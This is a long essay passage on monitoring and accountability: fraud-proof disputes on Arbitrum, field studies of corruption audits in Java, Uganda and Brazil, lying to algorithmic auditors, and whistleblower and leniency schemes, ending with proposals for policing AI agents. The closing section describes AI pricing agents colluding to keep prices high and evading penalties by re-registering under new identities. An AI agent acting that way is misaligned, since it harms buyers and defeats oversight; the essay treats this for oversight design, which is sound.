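An attacker who can't win a dispute may still be able to drag it out, leaving customers unable to withdraw. Arbitrum's original protocol allowed each party only one dispute at a time. Suppose ten attackers each put down a deposit. One backs a false claim and the other nine back the true one, and honest checkers can't tell these nine from real allies. The nine then challenge their accomplice one after another and lose on purpose, as slowly as the time limits allow. Alvarez and colleagues calculate a delay of about two challenge periods per attacker, or 20 weeks in this example if each period lasts a week.

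For this reason, Arbitrum limited participation to just over ten approved parties with established reputations. BoLD, short for Bounded Liquidity Delay, made it possible to drop the approval requirement. Arbitrum switched BoLD on for its main network on 12 February 2025.

Under BoLD, a party commits to the whole history of the calculation as well as its end result. Each true claim can then be halved in only one way, so a liar can't join the honest side and sabotage it with a bad move. Any honest person can continue from where a stranger left off without trusting the stranger, and a single deposit is enough to back the true result. Disputes all run in parallel and end within two challenge periods, however many attackers there are. Recording each of a trillion steps would take too much computing, so the parties first compare widely spaced points and record the steps in between only where they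 disagree.

These guarantees depend on the defenders having enough money. Arbitrum set the deposits so that an attacker has to spend ten times as much as the defenders. Against a $1 billion attack, the defenders would need about $100 million. People can pool their money to raise it, and they get it back if they win. In *Fraud Proofs Are Broken*, researchers at Cartesi, which has a rival protocol, object that an attacker may win everything in the rollup while a defender wins none of it. Cartesi's design eliminates false claims in a knockout tournament. This costs defenders less, but Alvarez and colleagues estimate that eight false claims could delay the result for five weeks, compared with two weeks under BoLD.

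### Who can challenge, and who does

Anyone can now challenge a result on the main optimistic rollups, though in practice a challenger needs technical skill and a lot of money. Optimism (2024) opened disputes to everyone on its network, OP Mainnet, in June 2024. Base, the other of the two largest rollups, did the same that October, according to The Defiant. Optimism's Security Council can limit challenges to an approved list again if the system fails, and Arbitrum's council can overrule any outcome.

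Smaller networks are often less open. L2BEAT, a site that assesses rollups, applies the label "closed proofs" when fewer than five outsiders can submit challenges, and warns that such a small group could collude with the operator.

Disputes appear to be rare. Alvarez and colleagues call a run without any challenge typical, and Anchuri and colleagues describe checkers who go unpaid because there is no false claim to dispute. Customers would notice if a large sum disappeared, so disputes are probably rare because few people have tried to steal one, not because false claims go undetected. But this doesn't show that anyone is checking, since a thief can't see whether the checkers are at work and may be deterred by a reputation for vigilance that they no longer deserve.

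A few more years without a false claim would not show whether checkers are paying attention, because false claims are rare in the model. With hourly claims, it predicts one false claim in 125 years with a single checker and one in about 22 years with twelve. Arbitrum's record before 2025 is also poor evidence about strangers, since everyone on the approved list had a reputation to protect. Planted errors or random puzzles would be more informative, because they measure attention without waiting for someone to attempt fraud.

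Base has since moved away from relying on challengers. It explained that every false result needed an active challenge, and that one could become final if challengers couldn't afford to fight them all. Under an upgrade that went live on 28 May 2026, reported in Bankless' *Base Deploys Its Azul Upgrade on Mainnet* (2026), a sealed section of a computer chip repeats the calculation and signs the result. Anyone can overturn a false result with a zero-knowledge proof, a short mathematical proof that a calculation is correct, which Ethereum can verify directly. The challenger wins the deposit, and no halving is necessary. Somebody still has to notice the false result unless the operator supplies such a proof every time. Base says it may do this in future, which would leave much less for watchers to do.

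### What a computer can settle

Halving a dispute forty times settles it because there is only one right answer, which everyone can calculate. Arbitrum's *BoLD* documentation states that only one history is correct for anyone running the standard software. If that software has a bug, all the honest checkers will reach the same wrong result and defend it, which is one reason to keep a council that can intervene. A challenge also can't succeed against a false input, such as a made-up share price, because the rollup will calculate correctly from it.

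In the hospital, a dispute of this kind could show whether the purchasing agent added up an invoice correctly or picked the lowest quotation in its log, but not whether the agent looked hard enough for other suppliers or whether the gloves were good enough to justify 12 cents.

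## Public money under watch: audits, newspapers and village meetings

When public money buys roads, textbooks or medical care, someone who suspects theft usually has to check in person, because no program on a blockchain can work out how much gravel is in a road. Economists have used field experiments to test who does this best. They choose some places at random for closer monitoring and compare them with the rest.

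### Digging up roads in Java

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) compared monitoring by government auditors with monitoring by neighbours in 608 Indonesian villages. In 2003, these villages were about to surface dirt roads with sand, rocks and gravel, using money from a national programme. The average project cost about $8,900, more than a typical village government spent in a year. In each village, an elected team of villagers bought the materials, hired the workers and accounted for the money at three open meetings.

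Auditors normally visited about 4% of projects. In 283 villages, officials learned before construction began that auditors would certainly come and would read out their findings at a public meeting. In the other 325 villages, the chance of an audit stayed at 4%.

To measure theft, Olken compared what each village said it had spent on its road with an independent estimate of the cost. The difference was the missing spending. After the work was finished, engineers dug ten holes, each 40 centimetres square, at random points in the road and measured the thickness of each layer. They multiplied this by the road's length and width to estimate the amount of each material. Surveyors asked suppliers and recent buyers what the materials cost, and asked workers what the project had paid them. Some sand blows off the trucks, so Olken also built four short test roads to find out how much material is lost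 without theft.

In villages with the ordinary audit risk, 27.7% of spending on the roads was missing, compared with 19.2% in villages where an audit was certain. The 95% confidence interval for this difference of 8.5 percentage points runs from about zero to 17 points. When Olken included related works such as culverts and retaining walls, the difference was 9.1 points and less likely to be due to chance.

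Unlike the hospital's purchasing officer, the thieves in these villages reported prices honestly but lied about quantities. An outsider can find out the price of gravel far more easily than how much of it is under a road.

The threat of an audit seems to have mattered more than the audit. Engineers measured the roads before the final audits, and villages that auditors had already visited during construction did no better than villages they had not yet visited. The auditors had also committed to their visits regardless of what they found elsewhere, so they couldn't cut back on audits once cheating fell, as the colleague in the inspection game does.

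Almost a fifth of the money was still missing when every project faced an audit, because auditors hardly ever had enough evidence to prosecute. They found fault in 90% of the villages, but mostly with missing receipts or skipped procedures. The penalty was usually embarrassment or the loss of votes at the next election. Where the village head was up for re-election within two years, Olken estimated that only about 6% of spending was missing when an audit was certain.

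Some officials may also have switched to favours that the auditors didn't examine. In audited villages, relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road, though officials who expected an audit may just have wanted workers they could trust. Even so, each audit reduced theft by about $468, more than its cost of about $335.

### Villagers who looked after their own wages

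The same experiment tested whether villagers would monitor the spending if more of them came to the meetings. Anyone could attend in theory, but Javanese villagers consider it rude to come without an invitation, and the village head usually decides whom to invite. Only 30 to 50 of about 2,500 adults normally came, most of them from the local elite. In two-thirds of the villages, Olken's team had 300 or 500 invitations sent out before each meeting.

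Where villagers received only invitations, about 15 more people came to each meeting, and attendees discussed corruption more often. But missing spending fell by only 2 or 3 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance.

The share of wages that went missing fell by 14 to 22 percentage points, depending on the method of calculation, but the share of materials that went missing hardly changed. Materials made up more than two-thirds of the cost of a road, so the total share missing barely changed.

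A common way to steal wages was to persuade villagers to work for nothing and then bill the project for their labour. Villagers had more reason to expose this than to report missing gravel, because workers could hope to get the stolen wages themselves, while more gravel would only make the road slightly better for everyone.

Olken's evidence counts against another possible explanation, that villagers could see missing wages more easily than missing gravel. Villagers' suspicions of corruption matched overcharging for materials but not missing wages. The invitations also had less effect on missing wages where more of the workers came from other villages and couldn't attend. Neither result is conclusive, but the comparison between wages and materials is unusually clean. The same people sat in the same meetings with the same power to demand money back, and the main difference was how much each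 of them stood to gain.

Olken also attached an anonymous comment form to half of the invitations, in case villagers were afraid to speak. People returned about 140 completed forms per meeting, and a member of the research team read out a summary. When schoolchildren took the forms home, missing spending fell by 5 to 9 percentage points, close to the effect of a guaranteed audit, though the estimate is imprecise. It didn't fall when neighbourhood heads handed out the forms. The comments collected this way were more favourable even though more money was missing, so the heads had probably given the forms to the project's supporters, which makes a reporting channel much less useful as a check.

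### Uganda's newspaper campaign

Javanese villagers had no simple way to know how much gravel the road should contain, whereas newspapers in Uganda gave schools a figure to check.

The Ugandan government paid primary schools a grant for each pupil through district officials, mainly for teaching materials and other running costs. A survey of 250 schools found that only about 22% of the money reached them in 1995, and that most parents and teachers didn't know the grant existed. From the end of 1997, national newspapers published how much money each district had received and when. By 2001, about 82% was reaching the schools.

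In *Fighting Corruption to Improve Schooling*, Reinikka and Svensson called the campaign "highly successful". To separate its effect from other changes at the time, they compared schools near a newspaper outlet with schools farther away. The nearer schools gained more once the campaign began, as would be expected if the published figures mattered.

Hubbard (2007), in *Putting the Power of Transparency in Context*, objected to other writers crediting the newspapers with the whole improvement, because Uganda had changed much else at the same time. The government had stopped sending districts a lump sum that they didn't have to account for. It had abolished compulsory school fees in 1997, which nearly doubled enrolment and made every parent aware that the state was now paying. Foreign donors had made their aid conditional on better monitoring, and officials had to post the figures on public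 notice boards.

The share of the grant that reached schools rose by about 60 percentage points. According to Hubbard, schools with access to newspapers improved by about 14 points more than schools without. This gap could understate the campaign's effect, because district officials may not have known which schools had seen the figures and may have treated all of them better. In 2004, Reinikka and Svensson suggested that the campaign explained nearly 75% of the improvement when such spillovers were included. They didn't repeat the figure in later work, and Svensson told Hubbard that they had become less comfortable with the assumptions behind it.

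Hubbard also calculated the amount of money that went missing. The total grant grew from about 8 billion shillings to 39 billion. Officials diverted about 6 billion in 1995 and 7 billion in 2001, a fall of 12% after inflation. If they had kept taking 78% of the grant, they would have taken about 30 billion in 2001. The reforms together protected most of the new money but did little to reduce the amount officials were already taking.

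Kuecken and Valfort (2015), in *Fighting corruption does improve schooling*, reanalysed the original data and confirmed that the campaign reduced theft. They found an increase in enrolment from the extra money only when they used a more accurate measure of it, and they could not confirm that pupils learned more. So there is fairly good evidence that publishing the figures helped, but no reliable estimate of how much of the 60-point rise it caused.

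The campaign made monitoring unusually easy. A head teacher only had to compare one published sum with one payment, and any shortfall reduced the school's own budget. The central government and its donors also wanted the money to reach schools, so a head teacher who found a shortfall could complain to them.

Disclosure did less where these advantages were missing. Hubbard cites an evaluation of a related grant for school buildings, which found that publishing the figures worked only in communities "literate and assertive enough to act when abuse was revealed". In some poor communities, people could be bought off. A 2003 report found that some respected head teachers were still stealing funds, often together with district officials. Parents had once paid more than half the cost of primary schools and had demanded proper accounts in return. After free schooling ended the compulsory fees, they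 had less of their own money at stake and less reason to inspect the books.

### Clinics and their patients

Patients gain directly from a better clinic, so they might seem ideal monitors. *Power to the People* (Björkman and Svensson, 2006) reported an experiment in Uganda that gave communities a report card on their local clinic. Residents and staff then met, first separately and later together, to agree on improvements. The trial covered 50 rural clinics, according to VoxDev's *Does bottom-up accountability work?*. In the final version of the study, published in 2009, deaths among children under five were about a third lower in the communities that took part. Residents also monitored staff more closely and used the clinics more.

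The result encouraged similar programmes elsewhere, but a larger trial in Uganda did not reproduce it. In *Can Citizen Pressure Be Induced to Improve Public Service Provision?*, Raffler, Posner and Parkerson (2026) studied 187 clinics and followed 7,288 households. They copied the original scheme as closely as they could, with report cards, community meetings that drew about 100 people on average, and a written agreement between residents and staff. Organisers returned every six months to check on progress.

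After 20 months, child deaths were no lower than in the comparison areas. Residents didn't watch or pressure the staff more, and they didn't visit the clinics more often. Treatment improved slightly. Clinics were 5.9 percentage points less likely to have run out of important medicines, and patients more often had privacy during examinations. The overall improvement in treatment was 0.07 standard deviations, well below the 0.2 that researchers conventionally call a small effect.

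Raffler and colleagues suggest reasons why residents didn't act. If a clinic has no malaria tablets, a nurse may have sold them or the government may never have delivered them. A report card shows that the clinic is doing badly but not whose fault it is, so staff can blame shortages. Residents also had no power to dismiss or fine anyone. Monitoring staff would have taken time, might have caused trouble with the authorities, and probably would have achieved little.

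Local government officials did have some authority over the staff. Treatment improved nearly twice as much at clinics where officials came to the meetings. The researchers had not assigned officials to meetings at random, so those clinics may have differed in other ways. But residents put no more pressure on staff there than elsewhere, which suggests that the staff were responding to the officials.

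The first trial may have succeeded because Uganda then had more child deaths that better use of a basic clinic could prevent. By the time of the second trial, the national death rate for children under five had fallen from 117 per 1,000 births in 2004 to 59 in 2014. Deaths did fall in the second trial in the areas where child mortality was highest at the start, although a result for one subgroup is weaker evidence than a result for the whole sample. A similar scheme in Sierra Leone, where child mortality was higher still, also reduced deaths. People there visited clinics more but didn't put more pressure on the staff. Some of the benefit in very poor places may therefore have come from drawing patients to clinics rather than from monitoring.

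Chance may also have exaggerated the first result, since 50 clinics is a small sample for measuring something as rare as a child's death. The second trial is probably the better guide for most African countries today, because their child mortality is closer to Uganda's 2014 level than to its 2004 level.

### Voters and courts in Brazil

In 2003, Brazil's federal government began choosing municipalities by lottery, having professional auditors examine how they had spent federal money, and publishing the reports. Voters could then remove a corrupt mayor, and prosecutors could take the mayor to court.

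*Exposing Corrupt Politicians* (2008), by Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan, measures how the audits affected voters. It compares mayors with equally bad records, some whose reports came out before the 2004 election and others whose reports came out after it. When auditors had found two corrupt acts, publishing the report before the election reduced the mayor's chance of re-election by about 7 percentage points. The effect was larger where a local radio station could spread the news.

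These voters didn't have to inspect any accounts, because auditors had already judged the evidence. Radio stations brought the results to people who would never have read a report, and the voters were going to vote anyway. They therefore had to do much less to act on a published audit than Ugandan patients had to do to act on the report cards.

But an election can't discipline a mayor who isn't allowed to run again. In *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (2018), Ferraz, Finan and Eric Avis studied whether audits made municipalities more honest afterwards. The lottery had drawn some places more than once, and auditors found about 8% less corruption in places that had been audited before than in places drawn for the first time. This proportional fall is much smaller than the one in Java, where missing spending dropped by about 30% of its original level. However, the Javanese officials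 knew they would be audited, whereas a Brazilian mayor knew only that auditors had come before and might come again.

An earlier audit also made legal action about 20% more likely. Avis, Ferraz and Finan built a model of a mayor who weighs the gains from corruption against the risks of losing office and of facing other consequences, such as prosecution. They estimated that fear of these other consequences explained most of the fall in corruption. The split between the two risks depends on the model's assumptions, since nobody can directly observe which one a mayor had in mind.

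In Java, by contrast, prosecutions were rare, and the audits worked best on village heads who would soon face an election. Whether officials expect a penalty may matter more than what kind it is.

### Lying to a machine

In all these experiments, people did the checking. Tax authorities and employers increasingly use software for this, and people may behave differently when software checks them. Protte and Djawadi (2025) tested this in *Human vs. algorithmic auditors* with 170 students at a German university.

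Each student secretly drew a card numbered from 1 to 6 and reported the number on a computer. One student per session then won €15 times the number they reported. Nearly all the cards were 2s, which the students didn't know, so the researchers could tell who had lied.

Before the winner was paid, either a person or a computer program might check the report. Higher reported numbers were more likely to be checked, and bigger lies were more likely to be penalized if checked. A student who drew a 2 and reported a 6 faced a 60% chance of a check and then a two-thirds chance of a penalty, so the overall chance of a penalty was 40%. A penalty cut the winner's prize to €15. On average, a winner who told this lie would get 0.6 × €90 + 0.4 × €15 = €60, compared with €30 for telling the truth.

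Half of the groups learned these rules in advance. The other groups knew only that a person or a machine would decide whether to check the card and whether to reduce the prize.

| Checker and rules | Honest | Lied by less than the maximum | Lied by the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, rules explained | 52% | 35% | 13% |
| Machine, rules explained | 51% | 39% | 10% |
| Person, rules hidden | 60% | 19% | 21% |
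| Machine, rules hidden | 42% | 11% | 47% |

The differences in how many students lied could be due to chance, but the differences in how much they lied are clearer. When the students knew the rules, it made little difference whether a person or a machine applied them. When a machine applied hidden rules, most of those who lied reported a 6.

This is probably because clear rules gave students a reason to keep their lies small, since smaller lies were safer. When the rules were hidden, students couldn't tell whether a smaller lie was safer. Bentham expected prisoners to behave if they were unsure whether the inspector was watching, but here uncertainty about how the checking worked made the lies bigger. An organisation that uses software to check claims could therefore explain that larger discrepancies get more scrutiny, without revealing which claims it will examine.

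Only 38 students faced the machine with hidden rules, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The penalties were also mild, since even a student caught lying left with some money, whereas real tax evaders can lose far more than they tried to gain.

### A score that other people act on

Software can also publish a record of how people behave and leave the punishment to their peers. In *Social Scoring Systems for Behavioral Regulation*, Loefflad, Chen and Grossklags tested such a system on 148 people, mostly students, in groups of four.

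The members of each group played in random pairs over many rounds. In each pair, one player could send the other up to 10 units of money. The amount doubled on the way, and the receiver decided how much to return. Sending money made the pair richer, but only a sender who trusted the receiver had reason to do it.

In two versions of the game, software graded players from A to E and lowered their grade if they gave back too little. Senders could look up a partner's grade before deciding what to send. In the opaque version, players saw their own grade only as a letter. In the transparent version, they also saw their points and the range for each grade. A third version had no grades, only reminders to be fair.

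| | Reminders only | Opaque score | Transparent score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average amount sent, out of 10 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 7.9 |
| Average share given back | 52% | 59% | 67% |

Both scores made receivers more generous, but only the transparent one made senders more trusting. Groups with the transparent score also earned more, and their members' earnings were more equal.

No player had to report anyone, because the software calculated the score from what players did. This prevents false reports, but it works only where a computer can record all the relevant behaviour and the rules define what counts as fair. Second-order free riders, who leave the punishing to others, weren't a problem either. A sender who gave less to an untrustworthy partner was protecting their own money, so punishing the partner cost nothing extra.

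The same readiness to act on the score hurt players who had lost their good standing. Senders gave a partner graded C about 3.5 units less than one graded A when the score was opaque, and 6.7 units less when it was transparent. The larger gap was two-thirds of the most they could send. Loefflad and colleagues suggest that players punished more firmly because they understood what the grade meant and felt surer of their judgment. If a transparent score were wrongly low, people would probably punish the person more heavily for the same reason.

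## Rewards and protection for insiders who report

Some frauds leave no sign that software could detect. If a clinic exaggerates a patient's illness to get more money from Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, the claim looks like an honest one. Medicare would have to re-examine the patient to discover this, but the doctor who treated the patient already knows, and so does any clerk whose manager told her to change the diagnosis code.

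Like Ostrom's irrigators, insiders watch others in the course of their work, with almost no extra effort. But reporting what they see can end their careers, so governments have tried to encourage it with rewards and laws against retaliation.

### Suing in the government's name

The False Claims Act, a US law against defrauding the government, lets a private person sue the accused on the government's behalf. The whistleblower files a complaint that stays secret for at least 60 days while the government investigates. The government can then take over the case, leave it to the whistleblower, or ask the court to dismiss it. A defendant who loses pays three times the damage plus penalties, and the whistleblower typically gets 15 to 30% of the money recovered.

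Whistleblowers filed a record 1,297 suits in the year to September 2025, up from 980 the year before, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*. Private suits accounted for more than $5.3 billion of that year's record total of settlements and judgments. The department's *Fraud Statistics* lists only $330 million in whistleblower awards for the year, about 6% of that amount. The government pays awards only on money it has collected, and the record total includes large judgments still under appeal, such as a $1.6 billion verdict against the drug company Janssen listed in TAF's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance*.

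Since 1986, whistleblowers have filed 18,253 suits, which have produced $61 billion in settlements and judgments and $10 billion in awards to whistleblowers. The awards average about $546,000 per suit before lawyers' fees, but many suits earned nothing.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, rewards whistleblowers without requiring them to sue. When a tip leads to a case with sanctions over $1 million, the SEC pays the whistleblower 10 to 30% of the sanctions it collects. The money comes from a fund financed by lawbreakers' payments, which is one way to fund the rewards for AIs that Brin proposed without saying who would pay. However, a useful tip can earn nothing. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) describes a whistleblower who explained complicated transactions and identified key witnesses, but received no payment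 because the SEC had not collected any money from the case.

Awards also vary widely from year to year. The law firm Outten & Golden (2026) noted that they fell from $255 million in the 2024 fiscal year to just over $60 million in 2025. They then more than doubled in 2026, according to Smoak's *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (2026). That recovery may not last, because smaller sanctions now mean smaller awards later. WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) reports that SEC enforcement actions fell to 348 in 2026 and the money ordered in them fell to about $1.1 billion.

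### Are private suits constitutional?

Defendants in private suits argue that whistleblowers use the government's power to enforce the law without answering to the president. In 2019 Clarissa Zafirov, a doctor, accused her employer and related companies of sending Medicare false diagnosis codes. A federal judge in Florida dismissed her suit in 2024, reasoning that she was acting as a federal officer whom the president had not appointed. No other court had ruled against private suits on constitutional grounds.

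An appeals court reversed that ruling on 1 September 2026. In *United States ex rel. Zafirov v. Florida Medical Associates, LLC*, Judge Branch (2026) wrote that a whistleblower doesn't hold a continuing office, because the role ends with the case and earns at most a single payment. The court left two other arguments for the Florida judge to consider: that the president has too little control over whistleblowers, and that only the president may exercise executive power.

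Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause* lists similar challenges before two other appeals courts. One is the Janssen case, which the court sent to mediation after hearing it in March 2026. Three Supreme Court justices said in 2023 that there were substantial arguments against private suits, but in May 2026 the Court declined to take up the question. Private suits continue everywhere for now, though a whistleblower who files today can't be sure the law will survive until the case ends.

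### One employee's choice

Suppose a billing clerk discovers that her employer has overcharged Medicare, and that a successful suit would recover $10 million. She thinks there is an 80% chance that reporting will end her career in the industry. That would cost her $500,000, because she would spend a year and a half without her $100,000 salary and then 14 years in jobs that pay $25,000 less a year. Her expected loss is $400,000.

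If she wins, she gets 20% of the recovery, or $2 million, and keeps $1.2 million after her lawyer takes 40%. But she estimates her chance of winning at one in five, so her expected award is $240,000. On these figures, she loses $160,000 on average by reporting.

| | Expected award | Expected career loss | Recovery at which she breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | $240,000 | $400,000 | $16.7 million |
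| Share raised to 30% | $360,000 | $400,000 | $11.1 million |
| Chance of winning doubled | $480,000 | $400,000 | $8.3 million |
| Career loss halved | $240,000 | $200,000 | $8.3 million |

Halving the career loss helps as much as doubling the award, without making a false report more lucrative. The example leaves out taxes, the years of waiting and the clerk's conscience. A clerk who dislikes risk would need better terms than these averages suggest, because she has a four in five chance of getting no award.

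Rewards that depend on the size of the recovery give insiders little incentive to report small frauds. The purchasing officer's fraud costs the hospital $100,000 a year. Even if all that money came from the government and the fraud had run for ten years, a recovery of three times the loss would be only $3 million, far below any figure in the last column.

### Do rewards bring out the truth?

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004 to find who exposed each one. Employees exposed 17%, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where the government pays many of the bills and the False Claims Act therefore often applies, compared with 14% in other industries.

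This comparison is good evidence that money matters, but not proof, because health care also employs many professionals with a duty to patients, and its staff may come across stronger evidence. The money also has to make up for what employees can lose by reporting. In the same research, 82% of the employees whose names became public said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had seen their duties change significantly.

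Employees also seem to report more when retaliation would hurt them less. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing*, found that employees filed more complaints about workplace safety when states made unemployment benefits more generous. These benefits make being fired less frightening, although they don't reward anyone for reporting.

Laws against retaliation offer uncertain protection, because the employee usually has to win a case after losing the job. In September 2020 Ventavia, a company that ran trial sites for Pfizer's Covid-19 vaccine, hired Brook Jackson as a regional director. Over about two weeks she repeatedly reported what she saw as breaches of the trial's rules to her supervisors. Ventavia dismissed her on the day she contacted the US medicines regulator, saying she was not a "good fit".

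In November 2026 an appeals court upheld the dismissal of Jackson's fraud and retaliation claims (Willett, 2026, *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group, L.L.C.*). The government had asked the lower court to end the fraud suit, arguing that it lacked merit, conflicted with public-health policy and would be a burden to litigate. The retaliation claim failed because Jackson had not alleged enough to show that she had done something the False Claims Act protects or that Ventavia knew about it. The Act protects efforts to stop fraud against the government, so it may not protect an employee who reports unsafe work without connecting it to a false bill.

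Rewards also attract bad reports. The SEC received about 27,000 tips in the 2025 fiscal year, and two people sent about 12,000 of them. The agency refused awards to 275 claimants and permanently barred five from the programme for frivolous claims. Sorting through bad reports takes staff time that could go to real cases. But a worthless tip rarely harms an innocent company, because nothing happens to the company until an investigator finds evidence.

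Rewards could encourage baseless lawsuits, which cost defendants money to fight. Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs*, compared parts of the United States where appeals courts had made private suits more or less attractive to whistleblowers. Stronger incentives led to more suits. The government also joined a larger share of suits, and a larger share ended in settlements. If most of the extra suits had been baseless, the government should have joined a smaller share. Settlements alone would be weak evidence, because a company may pay to get rid of a bad case, but the government's lawyers investigate before deciding whether to join.

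### Immunity for the first to confess

The best-informed insider is often a culprit. In a cartel, companies that should compete agree to keep prices high, and outsiders may not know about it. Competition authorities therefore offer leniency to members who confess. The first to confess and provide evidence escapes punishment, and later ones get smaller reductions. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) gives the example of a European truck cartel. The manufacturer MAN revealed the cartel and avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion. In 2016 the European Commission fined other members a total of €2.93 billion.

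Leniency for cartel members who confess makes what the partners know about one another dangerous to each of them. Suppose a member expects another $30 million in profit and faces a 10% chance of a $100 million fine. Staying silent is then worth $20 million on average. Without leniency, no member would confess, because confessing would mean paying the fine. With leniency, confessing is worth zero, because the member avoids the fine but gives up the profit. That is still worse than silence if the partner can be trusted. But if the partner confesses first, the silent member pays the fine and earns no further profit. Silence therefore becomes the worse choice once the chance of betrayal exceeds one in six.

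So leniency works mainly on cartels whose members already distrust each other. Paying members to confess can also break up cartels whose members trust each other. In this example, a reward of more than 20 makes confessing worthwhile even when the partner would never confess.

It is hard to measure whether leniency reduces the number of cartels, because nobody can count those that remain secret. Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, looked at the timing of US cases over 20 years. Discoveries increased soon after the United States strengthened its leniency policy in 1993, then fell below their earlier level. One would expect this pattern if the policy first exposed existing cartels and then discouraged new ones, but the later fall could also mean that the remaining cartels had learned to hide better.

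Laboratory experiments avoid this problem, since the researchers can see every cartel. In *Fines, Leniency, and Rewards in Antitrust* (2012), Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues had students set prices as rival sellers, with the option of forming a cartel and reporting it. Leniency led to fewer cartels but made the remaining ones more stable. Prices finally fell when the students could earn a reward for reporting, because they then reported cartels systematically. This fits the example above, though the students played for small sums and didn't risk being shut out of their industry.

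Cartels depend on mutual monitoring too. Each member needs to see whether the others are secretly cutting prices, so publishing prices can help a cartel as well as members of the public looking for bribery. Idowu and colleagues cite container shipping companies that publicly announced planned price increases. The European Commission suspected that the announcements let the companies coordinate, and had them stop publishing non-binding intentions.

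### What protects staff at AI companies

Employees of AI companies may know that a safety test went badly or that managers skipped it. Outsiders can use the finished model, but they can't see results the company chose not to publish. A law that protects only reports of crimes or fraud may not help these employees, because a dangerous decision about a new technology can be legal.

California's SB 53, a law on the most capable AI models that took effect in January 2026, partly fills this gap. It protects staff who report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. The Act sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Staff can report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, and the largest developers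 must also provide an anonymous internal channel. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the company has to prove that it would have dismissed them anyway.

SB 53's protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who finds the same evidence has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers suspected violations of the law. SB 53 does not protect contractors either.

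The European Union's Whistleblower Protection Directive of 2019 covers contractors, former staff and job applicants as well as employees, and requires safe reporting channels inside and outside the organisation. The EU's AI Act extends the directive to breaches of that Act. The directive also protects people who go public if the authorities fail to act in time or the danger is imminent. But the report has to concern a breach of EU law, so an employee who reports a risk that no rule covers may be unprotected.

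The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill that US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect employees and contractors across the country who report violations of federal law or substantial and specific dangers to public safety. An employee who suffered retaliation could get the job back with double the lost pay. The bill would also stop companies from using employment contracts to remove these rights.

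None of the three pays a reward. An AI employee could still earn one under the older programmes if the company misled investors or knowingly sold the government a system that didn't work as promised. Another bill from 2025, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, would pay informants 10 to 30% of the fines for illegal exports of AI chips, but it doesn't cover model safety.

Adding a reward to SB 53 wouldn't achieve much by itself. The Act limits fines to $1 million per violation, so a reward of 30% of the fine would be at most $300,000. Senior researchers may own company stock worth many times that, and a safety scandal would lower its value. Protecting their stock would matter more to them than a bounty.

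In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice and released former employees from the agreements. That July, The Washington Post reported on a complaint to the SEC alleging that OpenAI's contracts had also required staff to give up whistleblower awards and get permission before contacting regulators. SEC rules forbid companies from obstructing reports to the agency, and California's SB 53 bars contracts that prevent the disclosures it protects.

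Ordinary confidentiality agreements remain lawful for most other purposes. They can still stop an employee from giving unpublished test results to a journalist or an independent researcher, particularly if the results reveal a worrying trend but no violation. If the attorney general's office, as the official recipient, can't judge a technical warning, the employee may have nobody else to tell.

### Leniency for software

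Idowu and colleagues propose similar schemes for groups of AI agents. An agent that had colluded could escape punishment by reporting the collusion and handing over the relevant logs, though agents that reported later would receive less leniency. Other agents could earn bounties for reporting their peers. A third group, which they call shadow agents, would take no part in the market and earn rewards only for detecting collusion, so they would have no partners to protect.

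They also describe a scheme by Banerjee that protects an agent from retaliation by its partners. Suppose two sales agents charge the hospital 12 cents a glove when the competitive price is 10. If one cuts its price to 11 and the other retaliates by dropping to 10, the platform tops up the first agent's revenue. The threat of retaliation then no longer deters price cuts, so both agents should return to competitive prices without the platform ever having to pay.

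A reward or a fine affects a company because its owners want the money. To affect software, a reward or penalty has to change something that determines what the software does. Idowu and colleagues suggest lowering an agent's score, taking away its tools, memory or communication channels, or excluding it from the market temporarily or permanently. They cite an experiment by Chica and colleagues in which simulated platforms learned by trial and error to keep prices high. When the researchers penalized platforms for pricing above the market average, collusion decreased, and large penalties almost eliminated it.

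That penalty worked because the programs were still learning, and it entered directly into the calculation they learned from. An agent built on a language model usually doesn't change its underlying model after each deal. A lower score affects its later behavior only if the agent can see the score and tends to respond to it. Otherwise, the developer has to use the score in further training, or the company running the agent has to replace the agent. Taking away a tool, by contrast, limits what the agent can do whatever its goals.

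Fining the company avoids the question of which incentives would work on software. But it also brings back the conflict of interest in Brin's proposal, because a company fined for its agent's misconduct has a reason to stop the agent from confessing. Leniency could help if the company escaped the fine only when its own agent reported first.

Penalties also work only if agents can't escape them by taking a new identity. Idowu and colleagues point out that a developer could slightly modify a banned agent and release it as a new one with a clean record. This would undermine leniency as well, since an agent that can escape punishment doesn't need immunity. Colluders could even profit from reporting each other. Suppose two agents gain 10 by colluding, then one reports the other for a reward of 20 and the other pays a fine of 40. Together they lose 10. If the second agent avoids the fine by returning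 under a new name, they gain 30 and can repeat the scheme with the roles reversed.

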